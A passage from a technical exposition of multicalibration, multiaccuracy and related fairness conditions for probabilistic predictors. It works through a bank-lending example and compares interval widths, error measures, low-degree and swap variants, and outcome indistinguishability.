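Globus-Harris and colleagues then found the exact condition under which multicalibration makes a predictor as accurate as p*, measured by squared error. They assume that rescaling any function in the class C, or adding a constant to it, gives another function in C. The condition is that on every set of people over whom p* varies, some function in C predicts the labels with a smaller squared error than the best constant does.

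The proof that this is sufficient starts from a predictor that is exactly multicalibrated but less accurate than p*. For some v, the true probabilities must then vary among the people who receive the prediction v. Because the predictor is calibrated, v is the best constant prediction for these people. By assumption, some function in C predicts better than v on them. It can do so only if it is correlated with the remaining errors y − v, which contradicts multicalibration.

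For the converse, suppose p* varies over some set T, but no function in C beats the best constant there. A predictor can assign the average of p* over T to everyone in T, and p*(x) to everyone else. This predictor is exactly multicalibrated but less accurate than p*. The 200 urban borrowers from A are such a set if C contains only functions of community and residence. These functions are constant on the set, so they can't do better there than predicting 0.8 for everyone, even though half of those borrowers are certain to repay.

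## How the interval width and the tolerance enter

The bank's predictors use at most four different numbers, so sorting by exact prediction puts hundreds of borrowers in most categories. A predictor that returns many decimals may rarely give two people the same number. Multicalibration then needs, besides the tolerance α, a width λ for the intervals within which predictions count as the same.

### Why exact values fail

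If all 800 borrowers have different predictions, every category has a single member. Calibration on the whole population then requires |f(x) − p*(x)| ≤ α for everyone who is not exempt. With α = 0.05, at least 760 of the 800 predictions must be within 0.05 of the true probability. This has almost the same effect as making every individual a group of one, even though C contains only one group. The condition also can't be checked, because each category has only one label.

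The exact condition is also unstable. Suppose each borrower's true probability is the average for their cell of the bank's table. Predicting 0.5 for all 800 borrowers is then perfectly calibrated over the whole population. If each prediction then changes by a different amount, at most a millionth, lending decisions are unlikely to change, but each borrower is now alone in a category. The gap is 0.3 for borrowers in two of the cells and 0.1 for those in the other two, so the average gap rises from 0 to 0.2. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) explains that conditioning on f(x) = v makes calibration highly sensitive to infinitesimal changes in the predictions.

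### Categories from intervals

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore also define a version that sorts predictions into intervals. Choose λ so that 1/λ is a whole number. The intervals have the centers

λ/2, 3λ/2, …, 1 − λ/2,

and the interval with center v runs from v − λ/2 up to, but not including, v + λ/2. The last one also includes 1. With λ = 0.1 there are ten intervals, with centers 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. (Some papers use λ for the number of intervals instead of their width.) The category S_v now consists of all members of S whose predictions fall in the interval with center v.

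Write |S| for the number of people in S. A predictor is (α, λ)-multicalibrated on C if, for every group S in C and every category S_v with at least αλ|S| members,

|Σ (f(x) − p*(x))| ≤ α|S_v|,

where the sum runs over the members of S_v. Dividing both sides by |S_v| shows what this requires: the average prediction in the category must be within α of the average true probability there. The center of the interval plays no part in the comparison.

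*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* uses intervals of this kind because its data sets produce millions of different predictions. With a width of 0.1, all Latine patients whose predicted chance of a malignant tumor is at least 60 but below 70 percent form one category. If half of them have a prediction of 61 percent and half 69 percent, their average prediction is 65 percent. With α = 0.05, between 60 and 70 percent of these patients must have a malignant tumor.

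The size limit replaces the earlier exemption. For community A, with 400 members and α = λ = 0.1, the limit is

0.1 · 0.1 · 400 = 4,

so categories of one, two or three people are exempt. There are ten intervals, so fewer than 10 · 4 = 40 people can be exempt altogether, which is a tenth of the group. (The actual maximum is 27, with three people in each of nine intervals and everyone else in the tenth.) In general, a group has at most 1/λ categories, and each exempt one has fewer than αλ|S| members. The exempt people therefore number fewer than α|S|.

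This is why the limit contains λ as well as α. If the limit were α|S|, which is 40 people in this example, nine categories of 39 people each would be exempt, and the condition would not cover 351 of the 400 members.

The exact-value definition can exempt the worst-predicted members of a large category. Here a category is exempt if it has fewer than αλ|S| people, and otherwise all its members count. This limit shrinks with the group, from 4 people for community A to 2 for its urban cell, whereas Casacuberta and colleagues ignore the same rarely used predictions in every group.

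### Rounding to one value per interval

Errors on different predictions in the same interval can still cancel. To get a predictor that is multicalibrated at exact values, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues replace each prediction of f with the average prediction in its interval and call the result f^λ. They prove that if f is (α, λ)-multicalibrated on C, then f^λ is (α + λ)-multicalibrated on C.

Their wording doesn't make clear which average a person in two groups gets. They define the average over a category, and each category belongs to a group, so an urban borrower from A could get one average as a member of A and another as a member of the urban group. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) avoid this in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a paper about experts who see a classifier's confidence before they decide. They average over everyone in the population whose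 prediction falls in the interval, which gives one value per interval.

The proof works for this version. For any group S in C, the exempt categories contain fewer than α|S| people, so (α + λ)-multicalibration also allows leaving them out. In every remaining category, the average of f is within α of the average of p*. The value that f^λ assigns lies in the same interval as the category's average of f, so the two differ by at most λ, and the value of f^λ is within α + λ of the average of p*. The average of an interval's predictions lies inside that interval, so different intervals get different values. The categories of f^λ at exact values are therefore the same as the interval categories of f.

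Rounding can add nearly the full λ in the bound to a group's error when the group's predictions lie at one end of an interval. Suppose 1,000 people have predictions between 0.6 and 0.7. Twenty of them form a group in C, and their predictions are all 0.60, which is correct. The other 980 have a prediction of 0.699. Rounding replaces every prediction with the interval's average, 0.697, so the small group's error rises from 0 to 0.097.

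Rounding to the center of the interval, 0.65, would limit this error to 0.05. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) rounds to centers and proves that this adds at most half the interval width to the error. But rounding to centers can shift the average prediction over the whole population. In this example, it would lower the other 980 predictions by 0.049. Rounding to the interval's average leaves the overall average unchanged.

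Because the two errors add up, α and λ must sum to the desired total tolerance. For a total of 0.1, one could take α = λ = 0.05, which gives twenty intervals. The size limit in community A then falls to 0.05 · 0.05 · 400 = 1, so nobody there is exempt. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues typically take λ proportional to α. A smaller λ allows finer distinctions but requires more labels and computing time.

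Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also split their tolerance equally, but their experiments use only eight intervals so that most categories have enough data. Their groups are the cases in which a person's own confidence was low, medium or high, which gives 24 combinations of group and interval per task. They ignore any combination with fewer than 30 samples when they measure errors.

They also describe intervals that contain roughly equal numbers of people. These intervals are narrow where scores crowd together and wide where scores are sparse, so no category is very small. Each group gets its own boundaries. This works for them because no case belongs to two groups, but a borrower who is both urban and from A would receive two different rounded predictions.

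### What the width can hide

Suppose all 400 people in a group have a true probability of 0.70. The predictor gives 200 of them 0.62 and the other 200 0.78. With λ = 0.2, both predictions fall in the interval from 0.6 to 0.8. The average prediction is 0.70, so the category has no error. With λ = 0.1, the predictions fall in separate intervals, and each category has an error of 0.08.

Rounding at width 0.2 repairs this predictor, because everyone then gets 0.70. Without rounding, a bank with a cutoff of 0.75 would accept only half of the group, so the bank should use the rounded predictor. Rounding at width 0.1 would change nothing, because each interval contains only one predicted value.

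Now suppose the two predictions are correct, so 200 people have a true probability of 0.62 and the other 200 have 0.78. Rounding at width 0.2 again gives everyone 0.70. The result is still exactly calibrated on the 400 people together, but it no longer distinguishes the two halves. If each half is also a group in C, the error on each rises from 0 to 0.08. The theorem allows this, since α + λ is at least 0.2.

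Widening the intervals does not always make errors disappear. In the original example, where everyone has a true probability of 0.70, the measured error rises and falls as λ grows.

| λ | Intervals that contain 0.62 and 0.78 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.75 to 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0 |

Widening the intervals from 0.1 to 0.2 merges neighboring ones. The error of a merged category is a weighted average of the two old errors, so it can't exceed the larger of them. Widening the intervals from 0.2 to 0.25 moves the boundaries, and one of them now separates the two predictions. Two reports of multicalibration error are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same intervals. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (Jin, Ngo and colleagues, 2025)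 cites this kind of instability as one reason to avoid intervals.

### A single interval gives multiaccuracy

With λ = 1, there is only one interval, from 0 to 1, and every member of S falls in it. The only category is S itself. It can't be exempt unless α exceeds 1, so the condition becomes

|Σ (f(x) − p*(x))| ≤ α|S|,

with the sum now over all of S. Dividing by |S| gives accuracy in expectation on S. So (α, 1)-multicalibration on C is the same as multiaccuracy on C with tolerance α.

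The offsetting predictor gives 0.9 to urban and 0.3 to rural borrowers from A, where the true averages are 0.8 and 0.4. With λ = 1, there is only one interval, and the two errors cancel. With λ = 0.5, the predictions fall in two different intervals, and each category has an error of 0.1. Two intervals are enough to reveal the predictor's errors in A and in B, but not in the urban group, where the predictions 0.9 and 0.5 both fall in the upper interval.

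At λ = 1, the rounding theorem guarantees only a tolerance of α + 1, which every predictor meets. Rounding would give all 800 borrowers a prediction of 0.5, even if the original predictions were perfect.

### Relative and absolute tolerance

The allowed error α|S_v| is relative because it is proportional to the category's size. An absolute tolerance would allow every category the same total error, αN, where N is the population size.

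The difference matters most for small groups. Suppose a group makes up 2 percent of the population and its predictions are 0.3 too low on average. This is a large error for its members. But it contributes only

0.02 · 0.3 = 0.006

to an average over the whole population. An absolute tolerance of 0.01 would let it pass, while a relative tolerance would have to be at least 0.3. If every group in C makes up at least a share γ of the population, an absolute tolerance of αγ is enough to guarantee a relative error of α on each group. For α = 0.05 and groups of 2 percent or more, that is 0.001.

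Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also chose relative error to stop a predictor from passing by using many different values and giving each one to very few people. With the bank's 800 borrowers, exact predictions and an absolute tolerance of α = 0.05, each category may have a total error of up to 0.05 · 800 = 40 people. Suppose the bank gives the 400 borrowers from A ten different scores, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.010, with 40 people at each score. Their average true probability is 0.6, so if each score has a typical mix of borrowers, about 24 of the 40 will repay. The predicted number is close to zero, so the error is about 24, which is below the limit of 40. All ten categories pass, although the bank has in effect predicted that nobody from A will repay.

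Under the relative tolerance, a category of 40 people may have an error of only 0.05 · 40 = 2 people, so all ten categories fail. Using more scores doesn't help, because the allowed error shrinks along with the categories. Intervals of width 0.1 would also put all ten scores into a single category with a total error of almost 240.

### Worst category, sum and weighted powers

The conditions so far limit the error in the worst category that counts. Much of the recent work on how many labels multicalibration requires adds up the errors instead. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* defines the error on a group S as

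Σ_v |E[c_S(x) · 1{f(x) = v} · (v − y)]|,

where 1{f(x) = v} is 1 for people who receive the prediction v and 0 for everyone else. The multicalibration error is the largest such sum over all groups in C. Each term is the gap in a category multiplied by the category's share of the whole population. The sum runs over exact values, so the predictor must use a finite set of them.

A third form raises the gaps to a power p. Let B_v be the expression between the bars above and π_v the share of the population that receives the prediction v. The weighted L_p error on S is

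Σ_v π_v · |B_v / π_v|^p.

With p = 1, this is the ordinary sum. With p = 2, the formula squares the gaps, so large ones count disproportionately.

The three forms can rank predictors differently. Suppose C contains only the whole population of 800. One predictor has a gap of 0.05 in every category. Another is exactly right except for 40 people, who all receive the prediction 0.9 although their average true probability is 0.5.

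| Error measure | Gap of 0.05 for everyone | Gap of 0.4 for 40 people |
|---|---|---|
| Worst category | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Sum | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Weighted L₂ | 0.0025 | 0.008 |

The second predictor is better by the sum but worse by the other two measures. A lender who cares about total repayments might prefer it, although the 40 borrowers with inflated scores could end up with loans they can't repay.

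A relative worst-category guarantee bounds every category's gap by α. The shares of a group's categories add up to at most 1, so the sum of the gaps weighted by those shares is also at most α. With the exemption, the sum is at most 2α, the same bound as for the average error.

The opposite conversion loses much more. If the sum is at most ε, a category with a share w of the population can still have a gap of ε/w. For the 40 borrowers, ε = 0.02 and w = 0.05, which gives the gap of 0.4. A bound on the sum doesn't protect groups whose share of the population is smaller than ε. Even if every prediction in a group of 2 percent were off by 1, its sum would be only 0.02. The sum is measured relative to the whole population, so, like an absolute tolerance, it can miss large errors in small groups.

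To guarantee a small sum of errors, the absolute limit on each category has to be much smaller than the sum. With K intervals and an error of at most α in each, the sum could be as large as Kα, and rounding to centers adds up to 1/(2K). With ten intervals, rounding can add 0.05, so guaranteeing a sum of at most 0.1 requires a limit of 0.005 in each category. In general, a sum of ε requires about 1/ε intervals and a limit of roughly ε² in each. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* has to convert limits into sums to compare several older results, and the conversion makes some of them look worse than they do under their original error measures.

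The sum is at most the square root of the L₂ error, because the square of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the squares. For the first predictor in the table, this bound is √0.0025 = 0.05, which equals the true sum. For the second, it is √0.008 ≈ 0.09, more than four times the true sum. In the other direction, no gap exceeds 1, so squaring a gap never increases it, and a sum of ε guarantees an L₂ error of at most ε.

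The same number can therefore describe very different predictors. The paper proves that learning a predictor with a sum of ε takes about ε⁻³ labeled examples, while a weighted L_p error of ε takes about ε^(−3/p) for p between 1 and 2. The two errors are in different units, so the much lower count for L₂ at the same ε is misleading. A sum of 0.05 and an L₂ error of 0.0025 both give 8,000 examples, before constants and logarithms.

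Even among papers that use the sum, the error can differ by a factor of two. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) represents a group by a function that is +1 for members and −1 for everyone else, where other papers use 1 and 0. With 1 and 0, the offsetting predictor has an error of 0.05 on community A, because each of A's two cells contributes ¼ · 0.1. With +1 and −1, community B's two cells also contribute, so the error is 0.1.

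### Doing without intervals

For predictors with continuous scores, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* avoids choosing a width by using a definition that amounts to sorting the predictions into finitely many sets in whatever way makes the summed error largest. The error then no longer varies with the width as it does in the table, and the predictor with values 0.62 and 0.78 always has an error of 0.08. Moving every prediction by at most η adds at most η to the error, so a small error stays small after rounding. But the measure is as unstable as the exact condition. When each of the 800 borrowers has a slightly different prediction near 0.5, one can sort those with predictions that are too low into one set and the rest into another, and the error is again 0.2.

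Jin and colleagues keep the intervals for measuring the error but don't round predictions during learning. They object that rounding makes predictions less accurate, adds a setting that needs careful tuning, and can blur differences that matter to people with different cutoffs. Their method starts with an existing predictor f₀ and adds a sum of small decision trees to it. Each tree checks whether f₀(x) is at least some value and whether x belongs to some group, then adds one of four numbers depending on the answers. A standard program picks the trees that minimize the squared error.

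The guarantee depends on an assumption that they call loss saturation: running the method a second time on its own output would reduce the squared error by at most a small amount, ε_loss. Anyone who wants to measure the multicalibration error still has to round the predictions to a finite set of values. Suppose this raises the squared error by ε_round. Jin and colleagues prove that the summed multicalibration error of the rounded predictor is then at most

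√(ε_loss + ε_round).

If the two amounts are 0.0001 and 0.0008, for example, the bound is 0.03.

This holds because a predictor with a large multicalibration error can still be improved. Suppose the rounded predictor's summed error on some group is above α. Shifting each of the group's predicted values to the group's average outcome at that value would lower the squared error by more than α². The trees are flexible enough to make these shifts, so a second run could lower it at least as much. But a second run can lower the squared error by at most ε_loss plus the amount rounding added, so α² can't exceed that total.

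The theorem assumes loss saturation without proving it. Jin and colleagues argue that tree methods minimize squared error well enough that a second run would gain little, and report that the assumption held on all their data sets, which include census records, photographs of faces, images of skin lesions and online comments. Users can estimate ε_loss by running the method twice. The bound still depends on the rounding, but users can choose the rounding after training and try several versions.

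Globus-Harris and Livni Navon study a related method, proposed by Tax and colleagues, that improves a predictor in rounds. Each round treats the current prediction as one more column of data. An earlier analysis bounded the error only on average over the test functions, but Globus-Harris and Livni Navon bound it for every test function, with a single rounding step at the end. They also prove that this step is necessary in general, since without it the calibration error at exact values can be arbitrarily large.

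In Globus-Harris and Livni Navon's analysis, the method guarantees multiaccuracy if each round can only add a multiple of some test function b(x) to the current predictions. For multicalibration, a round must also be able to restrict this change to people whose current prediction lies in a chosen interval. This requires a more flexible learner in each round, which needs more data. They conclude that the intervals still increase the data requirement, but now do so through the learner.

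## Conditions between and beyond the two

The offsetting predictor is exactly multiaccurate on A, B, urban and rural, but its predictions are off by 0.1 in most of the categories that multicalibration covers. Two kinds of condition fall between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. The first requires both multiaccuracy and calibration over the whole population, and the second weights each error by a simple function of the prediction. Neither implies the other in general, but exact multicalibration implies both if the whole population is a group in C. Strict and swap multicalibration are stronger than multicalibration.

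### Calibrated multiaccuracy

A predictor satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy with tolerance α if

|E[c(x)(f(x) − y)]| ≤ α for every c in C, and

Σ_v P(f(x) = v) · |E[y | f(x) = v] − v| ≤ α.

The first line is multiaccuracy in its weighted form. The second is calibration over the whole population, averaged over the predicted values. Predicting 0.5 for all 800 borrowers passes the second line and fails the first. The offsetting predictor does the reverse. Of the 200 borrowers with prediction 0.9, 80 percent repay, and of the 200 with prediction 0.5, 60 percent do. The 400 with prediction 0.3 repay at exactly that rate. The calibration error is therefore

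¼ · 0.1 + ¼ · 0.1 + ½ · 0 = 0.05,

and the predictor fails for any α below 0.05.

This failure can cost the bank money. Suppose the bank lends to everyone with a prediction above 0.5. A decision is right if an accepted borrower repays or a rejected one would have defaulted. With the offsetting predictor, only urban borrowers from A get loans, and the decisions are right for (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.8)/4 = 65 percent of borrowers. Lending to all urban borrowers and no rural ones would be right for 70 percent.

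An exactly multiaccurate predictor can carry no information about repayment even when a rule in C is right for three quarters of people, as in the earlier example with four types of borrower. Casacuberta and colleagues construct an equally uninformative predictor for a richer C, which contains every function of the first two of three yes/no attributes. All combinations of the three attributes are equally common, and the label is their majority. The predictor reverses the third attribute and then takes the majority.

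Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Casacuberta and colleagues build similar failures for almost any class C of efficiently computable functions. They take a function that no member of C can distinguish from random, add it to p*, and subtract it from f, so no member of C can detect the difference.

Multiaccuracy guarantees some predictive accuracy when C contains a very accurate rule. If some rule in C is right for a share a of people, and multiaccuracy holds exactly, then predicting "yes" with probability f(x) is right for at least a share 2a − 1. This bound is 80 percent for a = 0.9, but only 50 percent for a = 0.75, which is no better than random guessing.

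Calibration over the whole population removes this limit. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that a cutoff of 1/2 is then right about at least as many people as the best yes/no rule in C, less at most 2α. The proof is short for α = 0:

1. Among people with prediction v, calibration makes the cutoff right for the larger of v and 1 − v, which equals ½ + |v − ½|. Over everyone, it is right for ½ + E|f(x) − ½|.
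2. Write a rule c as +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". It is right for a share ½ + E[c(x)(y − ½)]. Multiaccuracy allows f(x) to replace y here, and since c(x) is always +1 or −1, the result is at most ½ + E|f(x) − ½|.

Calibration makes confident predictions reliable, and multiaccuracy prevents the predictor from defaulting to 0.5 when C contains a better rule. With a positive tolerance, each step adds an error of at most α.

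The paper's other main result concerns Impagliazzo's hardcore lemma, a theorem in complexity theory. The lemma applies when every computation somewhat more complex than those in C gets a yes/no function g wrong on at least a share δ of inputs. There is then a weighted set of inputs, the hard core, on which the rules in C predict g hardly better than coin tosses. Trevisan and colleagues had built such a set from a multiaccurate predictor f of g by giving each input the weight |g(x) − f(x)|. This guarantees a total weight of δ, while the best possible guarantee is 2δ. Casacuberta and colleagues reach 2δ by requiring calibration and a version of multiaccuracy that multiplies each error by 1/max(f(x), 1 − f(x)).

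If f is calibrated, g is 1 on a fifth of the inputs with f(x) = 0.2. The older weights are 0.8 where g is 1 and 0.2 where g is 0, so they average 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 over these inputs. The new weights are 1 and 0.25, so they average 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. This is twice the error rate of a cutoff of 1/2 on these inputs, which is 0.2. By assumption, the cutoff errs on at least δ of all inputs.

Calibrated multiaccuracy is about as easy to achieve as multiaccuracy, which is much of its appeal, but it is weaker than multicalibration. Suppose living in town lowers repayment in A and raises it in B.

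| | Urban | Rural | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The predictions are exactly right on average in each of the groups A, B, urban and rural, and exactly calibrated over everyone. But urban borrowers whose prediction is 0.7 repay at a rate of 0.6, so multicalibration fails on the urban group.

### Low-degree multicalibration

Gopalan and colleagues strengthen multiaccuracy in small steps. They multiply each error by a weight w that depends on the prediction:

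|E[c(x) · w(f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ α for every c in C and every w in W.

For yes/no labels, degree-k multicalibration takes W to be the powers 1, t, t², …, t^(k−1). Degree 1 uses only the constant weight, so it is multiaccuracy. Each further degree keeps the earlier constraints and adds one per group, so the condition never gets weaker.

Degree 2 adds the weight w(t) = t, which counts errors on high predictions more heavily. For the offsetting predictor on community A, the new expression is

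¼ · 0.9 · (−0.1) + ¼ · 0.3 · 0.1 = −0.015.

The two errors no longer cancel, so degree 2 detects them if α is below 0.015.

This one extra constraint rules out overconfidence in every group, as exact calibration on the group does. Labels don't reveal the average of p*(x)² in a group, so it can't be compared directly with the average of f(x)². Degree 2 uses only labels and predictions. With α = 0, it requires E_S[f(x)²] = E_S[f(x)p*(x)]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right side is at most the square root of E_S[f(x)²] · E_S[p*(x)²], so E_S[f(x)²] ≤ E_S[p*(x)²], the same inequality as before. The offsetting predictor violates this inequality on A, where the left side is 0.45 and the right side is 0.40.

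Degree 2 also makes f at least as accurate as every function in C, measured by squared distance from p*. If C includes the whole population, the error f − p* is uncorrelated with f itself and with every c. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

E[(c − p*)²] = E[(c − f)²] + E[(f − p*)²],

so no c can be closer to p* than f is.

A predictor can satisfy degree 2 and still have large errors. Suppose it gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to a third of the population each, and the true averages are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.6. The errors are +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1, which sum to zero. Multiplied by the predictions, they also sum to zero, since 0.03 − 0.10 + 0.07 = 0. The predictor therefore passes degree 2 on the whole population, although people with prediction 0.5 have the event more often than those with 0.7. Degree 3 adds a check on the errors multiplied by the squared predictions. These sum to 0.009 − 0.050 + 0.049 = 0.008,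 which is about 0.003 when averaged over the population. In general, a predictor with K different values has K errors per group, and degree K with zero tolerance forces all of them to be zero.

Neither the degree-2 condition nor calibrated multiaccuracy implies the other. The three-value predictor satisfies the degree-2 condition but is not calibrated, so it fails calibrated multiaccuracy. The predictor that gives 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy but fails the degree-2 condition on the urban group by 0.01.

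As k grows, polynomials can approximate any smooth weight. Gopalan and colleagues call the limiting condition smooth multicalibration. It allows every w with values between 0 and 1 that never changes by more than its argument does. Full multicalibration is stronger because its weights are 1 on one interval of predictions and 0 elsewhere, so they jump at the boundaries.

Such jumps let tiny changes to the constant prediction of 0.5 create large calibration errors in the earlier example. Smooth weights avoid this. If the bank predicts 0.501 for urban borrowers and 0.499 for rural borrowers, a smooth weight can differ by at most 0.002 between the two predictions. The errors therefore still almost cancel, and the smooth error over the whole population is at most 0.0002. Gopalan and colleagues prove that changing predictions by δ on average adds at most 3δ to the smooth error.

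Full multicalibration implies the smooth version only if its tolerance is much tighter. To guarantee a smooth error of 0.1 with intervals of width 0.05, the tolerance for each interval has to be 0.0025. A learner who needs only the degree-2 guarantees can therefore use less data by aiming for them directly, especially when there are many labels.

### Strict and swap multicalibration

With a positive tolerance, it matters whether the group or the predicted value comes first. Write B_S(v) for what group S contributes to its summed error at value v, which is the gap in the category S_v times the category's share of the population. The ordinary multicalibration error picks one group and adds up its contributions. The swap error, which Okoroafor studies alongside it, picks a new worst group for every value:

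ordinary: max_S Σ_v B_S(v) ≤ ε

swap: Σ_v max_S B_S(v) ≤ ε

The offsetting predictor has a different error under each.

| Prediction | A | B | Urban | Rural | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Sum | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.075 |

The largest sum for any group is 0.05, which is the ordinary error. The swap error is the sum of the last column, 0.075. The swap error is always at least as large as the ordinary error. At zero tolerance the two conditions are equivalent, because both require every entry to be zero.

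Dwork, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back*, define a close relative, strict multicalibration. For yes/no labels it requires

Σ_v max_S (B_S(v) + B_S̄(v)) ≤ ε,

where S̄ is everyone outside S. If C contains S̄ for every S in C, this error lies between the swap error and twice the swap error. They also put the contrast in words close to the original definition:

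- **Multicalibration:** for every large enough group, the predicted values are right for all but a small share of its members.
- **Strict multicalibration:** for all but a small share of the population, the predicted value is right within every group that makes up enough of the people who receive it.

The first version allows each group to have its exceptions at a different value, as in this variant of an example by Dwork, Lin and colleagues. A lender has 20,000 borrowers, 200 in each of 100 towns. In town k, 2k borrowers are certain to repay, the others are certain to default, and everyone gets the prediction k/100. C contains one group per town. Group k consists of all the repayers in town k, together with half the repayers and half the defaulters from every other town.

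Each group has almost 10,000 members or more, and the predictions are exactly right for it everywhere except in its own town. The people there make up less than 2 percent of the group, so they can be exempt with α = 0.02. The ordinary error is 0.0025, but at nearly every predicted value there is some group whose members with that prediction will all repay, and the swap error is about 0.17.

This is acceptable for a lender who wants total repayments by group, but it misleads a loan officer who has to interpret a score of 0.5, because all members of group 50 with that score will repay. Dwork, Lin and colleagues regard such behavior as clearly undesirable if multicalibration is to serve as a certificate of fairness.

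The difference shrinks when a predictor uses few values. Each B_S(v) is at most the ordinary error, so with K values the swap error is at most K times as large. Rounding the lender's predictions to the centers of ten intervals keeps the swap error below

10 · 0.0025 + 0.05 = 0.075,

where 0.05 is the most that rounding can add. Dwork, Lin and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for strict multicalibration. They also note that earlier algorithms already achieved the strict condition, although no paper had defined it explicitly.

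For a learner with unlimited computing power, swap multicalibration takes more data than ordinary multicalibration. Okoroafor proves that swap multicalibration requires about d/ε³ labeled examples, where d is the VC dimension, a standard measure of how rich a class is. Ordinary multicalibration needs at most about 1/ε³ + d/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these bounds are 100,000 and 11,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. When estimating the error of a finished predictor, however, the swap error is easier to compute than the ordinary error.

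### Outcome indistinguishability

Outcome indistinguishability starts from a different question: if someone replaced the real labels with labels drawn from f, could a test detect it? For each person x, let y be the real label and let ỹ be an artificial label that is 1 with probability f(x). A test A takes a person and a label, and returns 0 or 1. In its basic form, the condition of Dwork and colleagues (2020) is

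|P[A(x, y) = 1] − P[A(x, ỹ) = 1]| ≤ ε for every test A in a chosen class.

In their example, a medical board checks predictions of five-year survival. The board receives patient files with either the real outcomes or outcomes drawn at random from the predicted probabilities. Even if the predictions were perfect, the drawn outcomes would differ from the real ones for many patients, so the board compares probabilities over the whole population.

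Tests that use only the person and the label correspond to multiaccuracy. The test for a group S returns 1 if x is in S and the label is 1. It returns 1 with probability P(S) · E_S[p*(x)] on real labels and P(S) · E_S[f(x)] on artificial ones. The difference is the group's average error times its share of the population. For the constant predictor and urban borrowers, the probabilities are 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.35 and 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. If every group's share is at least γ, passing all these tests with ε = αγ guarantees multiaccuracy with tolerance α.

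The converse also holds. For any one person, a deterministic test must do one of four things: always return 0, always return 1, return the label, or return its opposite. The label doesn't matter in the first two cases. The people in each of the last two cases form a group, and if f is accurate in expectation on both groups with tolerance ε, the test can't tell the labels apart by more than ε. So a class of tests can be turned into a collection of groups that are about as easy to compute as the tests.

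Tests that also see the prediction f(x) correspond to multicalibration. The basic test for a group S and a value v returns 1 if x is in S, f(x) = v and the label is 1. Its two probabilities differ by B_S(v), the contribution of S at v. The offsetting predictor passes the first kind of test on community A, since 30 percent of the population are members with label 1 under either kind of label. Once the test can look for a prediction of 0.9, the probabilities are

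¼ · 0.8 = 0.2 and ¼ · 0.9 = 0.225.

A single test can also combine the errors at several predicted values. Suppose it returns 1 for members of A with prediction 0.9 and label 0, or with prediction 0.3 and label 1. It then returns 1 with probability 0.15 on real labels and 0.10 on artificial ones, and the difference, 0.05, is the summed multicalibration error on A. For the converse, the four-case argument applies separately to the people at each predicted value.

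Including the prediction as an input to the tests helps only because the tests are limited. In this example, a prediction of 0.9 shows that a borrower from A lives in town, which a test can't determine from the community alone. The prediction would add no information to a test that could compute f(x) from x.

The same comparison extends the result on cutoffs to other costs. If a default costs the bank four times as much as turning away a good customer, it should lend only above 0.8. Dwork, Lin and colleagues prove that calibrated multiaccuracy is enough for this, using multiaccuracy in the sense that c(x) and the label together can't distinguish y from ỹ. With zero tolerance, the argument has three steps:

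1. The bank's decision depends only on f(x). By calibration, its expected cost is the same for real and artificial labels.
2. For artificial labels, f(x) is the true probability, so the best decision given f(x) costs no more on average than following any rule c.
3. By multiaccuracy, the expected cost of following c is the same for artificial and real labels.

The bank therefore does at least as well as the best rule in C, whatever the costs are. It can train one predictor and choose the cutoff later.

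Dwork and colleagues define two levels beyond multicalibration. At the third, a test can use the predictions for people other than the one in question, such as similar patients. At the fourth, it can use the predictor's code. The third level adds power only if the choice of other people can depend on the case being tested. If they must all be chosen beforehand and the test keeps only a short summary of their predictions, a somewhat larger class of second-level tests can replace it.

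The true probabilities pass at every level, since drawing labels from p* reproduces the real distribution, but a simple predictor may fail. Dwork and colleagues show that a predictor of size about s/ε² can pass tests of size s at the first two levels. For the upper two, they prove under plausible assumptions in complexity theory that no bound polynomial in the complexity of the tests and 1/ε can hold in general. They conclude that auditors of risk scores, such as those used in courts, should be able to query the algorithm itself and not just see its past predictions.

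## More than two labels: groups and predicted distributions

If the bank distinguishes between borrowers who repay on time, those who repay late and those who default, a predictor has to return three probabilities that add up to 1. With k labels, the predicted distribution is f(x) = (f₁(x), …, f_k(x)), and p*(x) is the true distribution. The label y becomes a list of k numbers, with a 1 for the label that occurs and a 0 for every other label. Extending multiaccuracy to this setting takes little extra work. Multicalibration can be extended in several ways, and the strictest is impractical with more than a few labels.

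### Average distributions in each group

Gopalan and colleagues, in their paper on low-degree multicalibration, apply multiaccuracy to one label at a time. With a relative tolerance for groups, this means

|E_S[f_ℓ(x) − p*_ℓ(x)]| ≤ α for every label ℓ and every S in C.

Suppose 60 percent of the bank's urban borrowers repay on time, 10 percent repay late and 30 percent default, while the average prediction for them is (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). With only two labels, repayment and default, the average prediction is correct, because the predicted and actual repayment rates are both 0.7. With three labels, it is 0.1 too low for repaying on time and 0.1 too high for repaying late.

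One can also compare the two average distributions as wholes. The usual measure is the total variation distance. For distributions p and q it is

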